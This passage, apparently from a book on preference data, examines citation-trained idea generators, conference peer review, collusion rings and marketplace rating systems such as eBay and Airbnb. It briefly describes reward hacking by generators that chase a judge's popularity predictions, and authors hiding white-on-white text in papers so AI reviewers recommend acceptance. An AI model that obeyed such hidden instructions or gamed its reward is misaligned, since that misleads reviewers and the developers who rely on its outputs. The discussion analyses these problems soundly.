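Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas with those of its untrained version, deciding by majority vote. The trained version won for 81.5% of 200 papers from the same months as the training papers and 83.0% of 200 later papers. When the researchers repeated the training with an untrained judge, the generator still won 73.0% and 70.5% of its comparisons, respectively. Much of the improvement therefore came from optimising for a language model's existing predictions of what would be popular, and a smaller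 part came from the citation data.

The trained generator's ideas were also compared with the three evaluators' own ideas. They won 61.0% of comparisons against GPT-5.2's ideas and 58.5% against GLM-5's, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro's.

The evaluators, like the judge during training, predicted which of two papers would have more citations. Tong and colleagues defend this choice by noting that the three models' majority vote was right for 84.4% of real pairs in their benchmark. But real abstracts normally report work that somebody has done, whereas the generated abstracts describe successful results from experiments that nobody ran, because the prompt asked for something like a typical paper's abstract. These invented results could make an idea look better than it is. No human experts compared the ideas, and nobody carried them out.

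### What the generator would learn to propose

The judge's written explanations hint at what it rewards, though they may not reflect how it chooses. When it correctly predicted that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 would get more citations than a paper on a tool for extracting information, its explanation mentioned Google's "brand power". It also preferred a report on a competitive language model to a formally verified method for a narrower problem. Both were good predictions of citations, but neither shows that the winner was better science.

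Even without Google's reputation behind it, a new research idea can address a fashionable problem, promise a method that works almost everywhere and have a catchy name. In one published example, Gemini 3 Pro chose the trained generator's idea partly because it was "better-branded". A generator rewarded for these traits would probably propose fewer replications of old experiments and fewer dictionaries for little-studied languages. Such work can be valuable even if few people ever need to cite it.

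If many researchers followed the generator's suggestions, their papers would cite more work on subjects that were already popular. A judge trained on those citations could then favour the same subjects even more strongly. The study did not test this prediction.

### The case for a community verdict

Tong and colleagues see citations as a verdict that a scientific community reaches over many years. They refer to the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Researchers who cite a paper usually work in a related field, and over time they can find out whether a method is useful. A single reviewer lacks this hindsight and range of experience.

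The results on conference reviews partly support this view. A judge trained on citations predicted which papers reviewers preferred, although the pairs were easy. Reviewers usually score a submission before it has had much time to collect citations, so they can't simply be following the eventual count.

But Hume also required good critics to be free of prejudice, and a scientist who cites a former co-author may not be. Waiting for more citations wouldn't necessarily correct this bias, because the same proportion could still come from friends. Cumulative advantage could even widen an early gap that arose by luck.

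The citation counts for recent papers also cover only a short period. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can be expected to receive in the future, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when those papers were about 7 to 19 months old. They acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first, and that their controls cannot remove every bias in the counts.

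### Learning one researcher's taste

Other developers train on an individual researcher's choices instead of citations from many researchers. These choices don't depend on how many colleagues a paper's authors have, though a researcher may still favour ideas that build on their own work.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, asked two researchers with or working towards a PhD to rate 2,000 AI-generated ideas each.

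They also collected ratings from three language models. They trained a separate reward model for each rater and used it to train a generator for that rater. The two people preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Random choices would produce at least 36 wins out of 60 about one time in thirteen, so this is only weak evidence that the method works.

The reward models provide clearer evidence that language models are poor substitutes for human judges of ideas. The model trained on the second person's ratings put 80.0% of that person's pairs in the right order, compared with 74.6% for the model trained on the first person's ratings and 45.8% for the one trained on ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the models trained on AI ratings also received a summary of earlier research, but it is a reason for caution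 about the ideas that Tong's three language models preferred.

Gu and colleagues also tried to prevent reward hacking. Before scoring an idea, they had another model rewrite it in neutral language, so that promotional wording would not earn a higher reward. They subtracted points for faults such as repackaging old work or presenting expected results as real ones. When they removed the quality penalties, GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI raters, preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. Removing the reward for matching Terra's taste made less difference, with the full version winning 51 of 76.

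Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, needed only 15 choices from each of seven quantum-computing researchers, much less work than rating 2,000 ideas. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so no single ranking could have suited both. The method started with a general taste learned from language models' verdicts and adjusted it to each person. On ten further choices per person, it scored 0.693 out of 1, compared with 0.680 for the general taste alone, a difference of about one choice in 70. The same adjustment applied to Tong's citation-trained judge gave 0.644, or roughly three fewer correct choices than the adjusted general taste.

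## Peer review at research conferences

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually asks other researchers to judge it. Computer scientists present much of their best-known work at annual conferences, which review thousands of papers at once. The reviewers are experts who explain their judgments in writing, and the organisers know who they are. But reviewers may also be the authors' friends, former colleagues or competitors.

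### From submission to decision

The organisers first match papers with reviewers. Reviewers look through the titles and abstracts and *bid* for papers they would like to review. Software then gives every possible pair of paper and reviewer a similarity score, based on the bids and on a comparison between the paper and the reviewer's own publications, and chooses the assignment with the highest total. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat three reviewers per paper and at most six papers per reviewer as common.

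Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the review process at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference whose 2021 programme they chaired. The conference received 9,122 papers that year, and more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers wrote reports and scored the papers. Authors had a week to reply, and then the reviewers discussed each paper. An area chair, responsible for a group of papers, weighed the reviews and recommended acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs compared standards across the 708 area chairs and helped the programme chairs make the final decisions. The process was *double-blind*, meaning reviewers and authors did not see each other's names.

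The computer scientist Michael Littman wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2021 that conferences typically accept 15 to 25% of submissions. He added that some countries tie promotions and salaries to the number of papers a researcher publishes at leading conferences.

Many reviewers have a direct stake because they have submitted papers to the same conference. Some conferences now require authors who submit papers to review others. This helps large conferences find enough reviewers. ICLR (2026), another machine-learning conference, reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 meeting. But the requirement also brings in reluctant reviewers whose own papers are competing with the ones they judge.

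### How often honest reviewers disagree

In 2014, the NeurIPS chairs sent about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they agreed on only 22 of them. (Littman writes that one committee rejected almost 60% of the other's choices, but the chairs' own table gives about half.)

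NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the two committees disagreed on 23% of them. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. Each committee again rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. They agreed even less about which papers deserved a talk or special mention. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. On 24 papers, the members of each committee were unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite verdicts.

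Careless reviewing can't be the only cause. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked authors to rank their own papers, and co-authors disagreed about the order of their joint papers around a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the quality that all reviewers recognise, the reviewer's general harshness and that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed harshness, individual opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation. Averaging three scores should cancel some of it, and the model implies a correlation of about 0.75 between the two committees' average scores. The observed correlation was 0.55. Discussion within each committee may be one reason for the gap. If members persuade one another, their scores move closer together, and the model would treat this agreement as quality that the other committee should also see.

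Higher review scores predicted more citations over the next seven years among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

Greater agreement between committees would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees chose papers by counting each paper's references, they would be consistent but wrong. Two committees that both favoured famous authors would also agree more often. Reviewing papers twice can therefore measure random error, but it doesn't reveal a bias that both committees share.

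### What an author's name changes

To look for such a bias, the WSDM 2017 conference on web search and data mining showed authors' names to only half of its reviewers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and assigned two people from each group to every paper. The experiment ended with 500 papers, nearly all with four reviews.

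Reviewers who saw the names favoured papers by well-known authors and institutions. Their odds of recommending acceptance were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author (one with at least 100 publications and at least three earlier WSDM papers), 1.58 times for a top university and 2.10 times for a top company. If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance of a positive review, these multipliers would raise it to 35%, 34% and 41% respectively.

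The true effects may be smaller than estimated. To compare papers of similar quality, Tomkins and colleagues used the scores from the two reviewers who couldn't see the names. But those scores had a correlation of only 0.38, so their average is a rough guide to quality. If famous authors do write better papers, the other two reviewers may have noticed some of the extra quality by reading, and it would be counted as an effect of the name.

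Names also affected who reviewed what. Reviewers who saw them bid on 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who didn't, and they slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies.

The experiment reveals more about status than about friendship. Its closest measure of a social tie was whether the reviewer and the authors came from the same country, which made no clear difference. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer-science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference were under-represented where reviewers saw names. This fits the effect of status, but conferences that hide names may also differ in other ways.

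*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment, avoided the problem of comparing different papers by using a single finance paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited about 3,300 people to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither.

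| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

These results come from 313 reviewers whose invitations did not name an author, so the name could not influence who accepted. Reviewers gave even the paper's figures and tables better marks when Smith was named as the author.

Huber and colleagues doubt that personal ties explain the difference, because few of the reviewers would have known Smith and he wouldn't learn who had written which report. They suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing, here Smith's career, spreads to the judgement of another. A busy reviewer might reasonably trust a laureate on a point that is hard to check, but this hardly explains the better marks for the figures. The experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast in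 status, so the effect is probably smaller for most authors.

Hiding names helps only if reviewers can't guess them. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50% of the time, and 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Many researchers also post their papers online before review, where a reviewer can search for the title. An author can also tell a friend which paper to look out for.

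### Marking down a rival

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*, studied rivalry in a laboratory. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions (Balietti, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, The Conversation). In each round, reviewers scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10. High-scoring pictures went on display and earned their creators money.

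In one version of the game, every displayed picture earned a fixed amount. In the other, the artists whose pictures were displayed split one reward. If three artists split $12, for instance, each receives $4, but if one of them gets a rival rejected, the remaining two receive $6 each. When the reward was split, some reviewers gave unfairly low scores to pictures that competed with their own, and reviewers agreed less with one another. The researchers also asked 620 outside raters to judge the pictures. By the raters' standard, competition caused reviewers to reject more good work, whereas without it they accepted more weak work. But competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative.

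The incentive to get a competing paper rejected is much weaker at a large conference. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers for 2026, so one rejection would hardly improve a reviewer's own chances. A reviewer who is working on the same problem and wants to publish first may still be tempted. Jecmen and colleagues also describe *torpedo reviewing*, in which two or three opponents of a new line of research bid to review papers about it and give them terrible reviews.

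Organisers could divide authors into two groups, have each group review only the other's papers, and accept a fixed number of papers from each. Reviewers could not then improve their own papers' chances by marking down the papers they review. But only half of the experts would be available to review each paper, and the rule would not deter reviewers who mark a paper down because they dislike the research.

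### Collusion rings

Reviewers can also cheat by being too generous. Littman describes a collusion ring at an unnamed artificial-intelligence conference. The members tell one another the titles of their papers, which defeats the double-blind rule. They conceal their connections and bid for one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. If the software assigns them the papers, they write very positive reviews and may lobby the area chair in private. Some members have sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they discovered. Other members have temporarily changed their names in the conference system, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

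When a paper has three reviewers, one friend gives a third of the scores, and two friends can outvote the honest reviewer. By comparison, the twenty friends who swung the vote between two equally good answers were only a fifth of the voters.

Collusion rings are hard to prove. Each reviewer handles only a few papers, which leaves little data for a statistical test, and a dishonest review may read like an honest, enthusiastic one. Honest committees often disagree, so a surprising acceptance isn't suspicious in itself. Littman gives no estimate of how common rings are.

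*Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) looks for ways to assign reviewers that avoid closed loops, in which, for example, A reviews B's paper, B reviews C's and C reviews A's. This would stop members of a collusion ring from trading reviews in a circle at a single conference, but a reviewer could still return the favour at another one.

Collusion rings get much of their power from bidding on papers. Jecmen and colleagues used data from ICLR 2018 to simulate a reviewer who bids for one target paper and against all the others. When reviewers were matched only by their past work, the eighth-best match for a paper was never assigned to it, but dishonest bids could guarantee the assignment. With dishonest bids, even the hundredth-best match got the paper more than a quarter of the time.

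### Assigning reviewers by lottery

Jecmen and colleagues propose to limit the chance that any particular reviewer is matched with any particular paper. Suppose Maria and Tom must each review one of two papers, and Maria's friend wrote the first. Maria's similarity score is 10 for her friend's paper and 6 for the other, while Tom's scores are 6 and 8. The usual method always gives Maria her friend's paper, because that produces the highest total score, 18.

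If no reviewer may have more than a 50% chance of getting any given paper, the software has to choose at random, with equal odds, between this assignment and the reverse, which has a total of 12. The average total falls to 15, a loss of one-sixth, and Maria reviews her friend's paper only half the time. If two friends hope to review each other's papers and the draws are independent, both will succeed only a quarter of the time.

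The full method does the same for thousands of pairs. The organisers set a maximum probability for each pair and can choose a lower limit for people who have worked together. The software calculates the probabilities that give the highest expected similarity within those limits. It then draws an assignment that follows the probabilities and gives every paper the right number of reviewers. On the ICLR 2018 data, which covered 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a 50% limit preserved 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity. The loss is smaller than in the example, probably because most papers had several suitable reviewers.

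A large ring can get around the limit. If six members bid for the same paper and each has a 50% chance of reviewing it, they will fill all three places every time. The method can therefore also bar two people from the same group, such as a university, from reviewing the same paper. In a test that placed reviewers in random groups of 15, this caused no further loss of similarity. Real colleagues often share a specialism, so separating them could reduce similarity further. Separating colleagues also wouldn't stop a ring whose members all work at different universities.

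Organisers might instead want to keep apart any two reviewers they suspect. Jecmen and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Nobody can measure how much cheating the lottery would prevent at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers are cheating. The lottery also doesn't prevent deals that people make after the assignment.

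### The OpenReview leak

Such deals became much easier to make in November 2025. On 27 November, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to run their reviewing, could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but somebody had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, and those details then circulated online. The organisers also found a user posting comments that named the reviewers of 600 papers.

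ICLR soon received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. People with no role in the reviewing harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. Because some people may have known about the bug since 11 November, the organisers could no longer trust changes reviewers had made during the discussion. They froze the discussion, restored the earlier reviews and scores, and gave every paper a new area chair, so that nobody would know whom to pressure. Authors who had honestly persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase, but the new area chairs could still read the authors' replies and the discussion, and had to judge how it would have ended.

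ICLR later found that the overall relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in previous years, and took this as a sign that its approach had worked. This is only weak evidence about individual papers, since two committees in the NeurIPS experiments accepted similar numbers of papers but disagreed on half of their choices.

ICLR investigated the reported cases. It banned members of its community who had taken part, and it rejected their papers. ACL, an association for research on language technology, warned that anyone who used the leaked names could be banned from its conferences for several years. The leak may have done little damage elsewhere. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on its reviewing as very minor, because nearly all reviews were already final.

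### Reviews written by language models

Some conference reviewers, like some paid annotators, hand their work to a language model. ICLR (2025) requires reviewers for its 2026 meeting to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for its output. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and alerted the area chair if both classified it as entirely machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, so the area chairs treated the result as one sign of low quality among others. ICLR says it will remove reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor reviews.

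Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to recommend acceptance. A language model has no friendships with authors that could bias its review, but it can follow these instructions. If the text is white on a white page, a human reader won't notice it. A reviewer who uploads the file to a chatbot may receive a favourable review without knowing why, and would have to read the paper to notice that the praise is undeserved. Organisers can search submitted files for hidden text, which makes this trick easier to prove than a private agreement between friends.

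### How review scores differ from preference labels

Conference reviewers have to declare conflicts of interest so organisers can avoid assigning them papers by friends and colleagues. The software at WSDM 2017 also looked for authors and reviewers with the same email domain. A collusion ring can hide its connections, but the rule still excludes honest people who would find it hard to be neutral. A forum member can vote for a friend's answer without disclosing the friendship.

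Reviewers also have to give reasons. The WSDM reviews averaged about 2,070 characters, whereas a preference label records only which answer the rater preferred. An area chair can discount a high score that comes with no argument. Written reasons don't always expose a bias, though. The reviewers who gave Smith's figures better marks could probably have found something to praise in them.

Authors can reply to their reviewers. If a reviewer complains that an experiment lacks a comparison that is in the appendix, the authors can point to the page. When an annotator makes a similar oversight and rejects a correct chatbot answer, there is usually nobody to object, and the mistake becomes training data.

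The area chair can then overrule the reviewers. ICLR expects area chairs to consider the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment, so two high scores from friends don't automatically get a paper accepted. Peer prediction and similar methods can reward annotators for honesty, but they rely on patterns in the labels, and nobody reads the disputed answer. The ring that Littman described had realised that the area chair's power also makes area chairs worth lobbying.

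A dishonest review affects the decision on one paper at one conference, whereas a dishonest preference label can affect every text that a reward model later scores, as with the forum members' running jokes. The review may also displace another paper, but that paper can be submitted elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to later publications or other outlets. Conferences publish many of their reviews, so a developer could train a reward model on them. A model trained only on the reviewers' scores would miss the benefit of their reasons, the authors' replies and the area chairs' corrections.

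## Ratings between buyers and sellers, hosts and guests

On many online marketplaces, each side can rate the other, as buyers and sellers did on eBay for years and guests and hosts still do on Airbnb. Economists call this a two-sided reputation system. It helps strangers decide whom to trust and gives both sides a reason to behave well. But anyone thinking of leaving a bad rating has to consider that they may get one back.

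### Retaliation on eBay

In 2007, 84 million people traded goods worth $60 billion on eBay. After each sale, the buyer and seller could rate the transaction as positive, neutral or negative and add a short comment, which the site published immediately. A member's feedback score was the number of members who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. The score included ratings earned both as a buyer and as a seller. About 65% of traders had been both, so a negative rating received as a buyer could hurt a member later as a seller.

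*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both did so in 64%. Sellers in particular often waited for the buyer to rate first. They left a rating 87% of the time if the buyer had already done so and 51% of the time if not.

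The two sides' ratings also tended to match. When both left a rating, the seller was critical about 60% of the time if the buyer was critical, and less than 0.1% of the time if the buyer was positive. (These counts treat neutral and mutually withdrawn ratings as critical.) A bad transaction can annoy both people, for example when the buyer pays late and the seller therefore ships late.

The order of the ratings is better evidence of retaliation. The correlation between the two ratings (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect match) was 0.88 when the seller rated second but 0.35 when the buyer did. The order shouldn't matter if both sides were simply describing the same transaction. When both ratings were critical, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer's rating was negative, but after about three days if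 it was positive. When a buyer criticised a seller who had praised them, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to rate first.

Sellers had reasons to retaliate besides anger. Future buyers could see the retaliation in the seller's history and might hesitate to complain. eBay also deleted a pair of ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them, so a seller who answered a negative rating with another could offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same.

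Both sides were critical in less than 1.2% of mutual ratings. Bolton and colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation did far more damage than retaliation itself, because dissatisfied buyers kept quiet. Deleting retaliatory ratings would not have recovered those missing complaints. Two-thirds of the rated members in their data had a perfect record, yet they cite an earlier estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. That estimate depends on assumptions about people who left no rating, but even half as much dissatisfaction would be hard to find in the published scores.

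Reciprocity also led people to rate many good transactions that they would otherwise have been too busy to rate. Sellers often wrote to a buyer after a smooth sale to say they had left a positive rating and would welcome one in return. A redesign that removed every form of reciprocity might have lost these ratings.

### Two ways to stop a seller from answering back

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on two possible changes. The first would hide both ratings until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed, so a seller could not react to the buyer's rating. The second would keep the existing ratings but let buyers add a separate, more detailed rating of the seller, which the seller could not trace or answer.

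Other websites had already tried similar rules. RentACoder, where companies hired programmers, began hiding ratings in 2005. The average correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 over the previous 15 months to 0.21 over the next 21 months, while the average rating didn't change significantly. On eBay's Brazilian site, MercadoLivre, which also hid ratings, buyers were critical 19% of the time, compared with 1.4% on the US site. But Brazilian buyers may have been less satisfied for other reasons, such as the postal service.

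To separate the effect of the rules from such differences, the researchers ran a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item from one seller. The seller saw the price and then chose the item's quality, from 0 to 100%. Suppose the winner valued a perfect item at 200 points and paid 150. Providing full quality cost the seller 100 points, so the buyer and seller each gained 50. At zero quality, the seller kept all 150 points and the buyer lost 150. The participants took turns as buyers and sellers, and future bidders could see their scores. One group of students used eBay's existing rules, one used hidden ratings and one had the additional rating for buyers.

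The software took the payment automatically, so buyers could not cheat. A seller therefore had no honest reason to give a buyer a bad rating.

| | Existing rules | Hidden ratings | Additional buyer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ordinary ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |

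Buyers became stricter under both new systems, mainly about items of middling quality, since everyone already praised perfect items and complained about worthless ones. Under the existing rules, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains and lost the rest to poor quality and to items going to the wrong bidder. The additional rating raised the gains by 27%, which was statistically significant. Hidden ratings raised them by 16%, which was not, but with eight independent groups of students under each system, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

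The correlation between buyers' and sellers' hidden ratings was still 0.41, which is odd in a market where no buyer could misbehave. A likely explanation is that sellers who ship junk can anticipate a bad rating and mark the buyer down in advance, even without seeing what the buyer wrote.

eBay chose the additional rating and introduced it worldwide by May 2007. Buyers could give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, delivery time and postage costs. Sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten ratings. Some buyers immediately used the new stars to say what they would not say openly. Among those whose stars averaged 1, about 15% gave the same seller a positive ordinary rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who gave one star and an openly negative rating.

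Bolton and colleagues also report that after the change, sellers with relatively good star ratings became more likely to sell their items, and those with relatively poor ratings less likely. eBay asked the researchers to keep the figures confidential, so outsiders can't judge the size of this effect. In 2008, eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

### Revealing both reviews at once on Airbnb

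Airbnb tested the other proposal in a field experiment. Until May 2014, Airbnb published each guest's or host's review as soon as they submitted it, so the other party could read it before writing their own. From 8 May, Airbnb hid reviews for a randomly chosen third of hosts until both sides had written one or 14 days had passed since checkout. For another third, reviews still appeared immediately but the same 14-day limit applied, so the two groups differed only in when people could see the reviews.

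Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, analysed stays that ended between 10 May and 12 June 2014. They used only each host's first stay in that period, because the new system might have affected who booked afterwards. The group with immediate publication contained about 60,000 stays.

Retaliation fell because guests could no longer answer a bad review with the lowest rating. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that the share of stays after which guests gave the host one star dropped by 31%. Milder criticism also became more common. Reviews with negative text rose by 12% among guests and 17% among hosts, and the share of five-star ratings from guests fell from 74% to 73%.

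The average rating fell by only 0.25%, or a little over a hundredth of a star, because the two changes pushed it in opposite directions. The average alone therefore doesn't show most of what the experiment changed. Mantica reports in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* that the criticism came from people who would have written a review under either system, so the new rules seem to have made existing reviewers more candid instead of merely attracting harsher ones.

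Hiding ratings had made people in the laboratory less willing to leave them, but on Airbnb it raised the share of stays with a review by about two percentage points for guests and seven for hosts. Fradkin and colleagues attribute the increase to users' curiosity about what the other person wrote and their wish to have their reviews visible to others. An Airbnb user can reveal a waiting review by writing one. The students in the laboratory could reveal only a positive, neutral or negative mark, and they had to give up a point to leave a rating.

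The experiment had no detectable effect on the market. Much more informative reviews should have shifted bookings away from worse hosts, but the researchers found no such shift. Guests with hidden reviews booked about 1% fewer nights by the start of 2015, a difference too uncertain to mean much. Rounding may partly explain the result. Airbnb displayed a listing's average rating to the nearest half star, so a change of a hundredth of a star would almost never appear on the page.

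*More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) describes how Airbnb nevertheless adopted the system for everyone in July 2014. Faster and more frequent reviews were useful to the company even if they didn't change travellers' choices.

### Courtesy to someone you have met

Hiding reviews works against retaliation because people have to know, or at least guess, what the other person wrote before they can retaliate. Courtesy doesn't depend on that knowledge, so it can still affect reviews. A guest who spent the weekend in a host's spare room and got a lift to the station may leave out the mouldy shower whether or not the host has already posted a review.

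*Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, 2015), an early draft of the research on Airbnb, looked for this courtesy by comparing guests' public reviews with their anonymous feedback. Airbnb asked guests whether they would recommend the place and never displayed the answer. About 97% said yes, so most good ratings were probably sincere. But 6% of those who said no still gave the host five stars in public, and such mismatches continued when Airbnb hid the reviews.

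The mismatch was more common when the host was likely to have met the guest. The researchers compared hosts who sometimes rented out a whole home and sometimes only a room in it. Among guests who privately would not recommend the place, those in a single room were more likely to give four or five stars. Mismatches also became rarer once a host managed several properties, perhaps because guests then saw the host as a business. Some guests who had left no review said in a survey that they didn't want to cause bad feelings or damage the host's reputation.

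Neither comparison is an experiment. Someone who rents a room usually pays less and may think a fair rating should allow for that. Still, comparing each host with themselves rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that hosts who rent out rooms are nicer people.

Bad stays probably go unreported more often because guests write no review than because they are polite or fear retaliation. The draft's model estimates that 56% of guests' negative experiences are missing from review text, largely because many of those guests write none. In a separate experiment, Airbnb took guests who had stayed at a listing with no reviews and hadn't reviewed it within nine days, and offered half of them a $25 coupon for writing a review. The offer raised their review rate from 26% to 43%. Their share of five-star ratings fell from 69% to 61%, mainly because more of the less satisfied guests left ratings.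 A dataset of voluntary ratings also lacks the opinions of people who chose not to rate, and hiding or revealing reviews doesn't supply them.

### Why ratings creep upwards

By 2019, more than 71% of Airbnb listings in the United States displayed the maximum five stars, according to Decker's *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* (2022). Airbnb may have little reason to object, because in Decker's model, giving every adequate listing five stars increases the company's market share and profit. Travellers consider more listings that they might otherwise have passed over for a hotel.

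*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers also became substantially more positive over time in five online marketplaces. Holtz and Fradkin report that ratings on Upwork, where clients hire freelancers, rose from 2005 onwards, and that 80.7% were between 4.75 and 5 stars in 2014.

Some of this increase may be deserved, since a marketplace can improve its service and remove bad sellers. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, a 2017 version of the research, Filippas, Horton and Golden estimated that at least 35 to 45% of the rise in one marketplace came from lower standards. They call this part reputation inflation.

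Ratings can inflate even when nobody colludes or makes threats. Suppose the average freelancer has 4.2 stars, and a client thinks her freelancer did an average job. An honest 4.2 does him no harm. But if she likes him and rounds up to 4.5, and other clients do the same, the average becomes 4.5 and a 4.2 starts to look bad. The next client who wants to be kind has to give more than 4.5. Filippas and colleagues trace the pressure to raters' wish not to harm the person they rate. Ratings work because bad ones do harm, but over the years that harm makes people unwilling to give them.

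Private ratings provided a test of this explanation. The marketplace added a confidential question alongside the usual public rating, and clients answered it candidly while their answers stayed private. When the marketplace began to make this feedback public, the new ratings started to inflate too. Better work can't easily explain the timing, since freelancers would have had to start improving just as the feedback became public.

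Inflation would make such ratings harder to use as preference data. If a developer paired a job from 2006 with one from 2014, the later job would often be labeled better only because clients had become more generous. Comparing only jobs from the same month would avoid this, much as the Reddit datasets control for when a comment appeared. It would not help once nearly everyone has five stars, because equal ratings don't show which job was better.

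Direct comparisons prevent this kind of inflation because an annotator who chooses between two answers cannot favor both. A user could in principle give a thumbs-up or a heart to every reply, but users have little reason to lower their standards out of pity, since a chatbot doesn't depend on ratings for its livelihood.

### Buying reviews

Retaliation and inflation distort ratings from real customers. Sellers can also buy ratings. Airbnb accepts a review only after a booking, so fake reviews are probably rare there, according to the 2015 draft. Fake reviews are easier to post on hotel sites that accept reviews from anyone.

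Requiring a purchase is a weaker defence against fake reviews when the product is cheap. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. A recruit bought the product on Amazon, gave it a good review and got the money back from the seller, so Amazon's records showed a genuine purchase. A five-star review of a $20 kettle costs the seller little more than $20.

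The researchers followed products on Amazon while sellers were recruiting fake reviewers and afterwards. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose briefly. Once a seller stopped buying reviews, the average fell and one-star reviews became more common, especially for new products. This suggests that most sellers who bought fake reviews were not good sellers trying to get noticed. Customers who had trusted the ratings were disappointed, though their complaints later warned others.

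In October 2024, a rule against this trade took effect from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. It bans businesses from buying or selling fake reviews, including reviews by people who don't exist, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The agency can seek fines from those who knowingly break the rule. The ban on conditional payment would not cover Airbnb's coupon, because guests received it whatever they wrote.

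### What a buyer's rating has that a label lacks

A marketplace rating usually comes from someone who paid for the thing and used it. Someone who bought a kettle knows whether it leaks. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers about repairing a kettle probably has no broken kettle to try them on. A chatbot's user may have one, and a reaction button resembles a marketplace rating in that way. But the button appears with the reply, so many users will press it before trying the advice.

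Sellers can respond to buyers' ratings, which lets them retaliate but also lets an honest seller point out that the buyer ordered the wrong size. A chatbot doesn't rate its users, so they have no retaliation to fear when they press thumbs-down. Goodwill can still make their ratings kinder, as it can for the guest in the spare room, and nobody corrects a user who marks a true answer as wrong.

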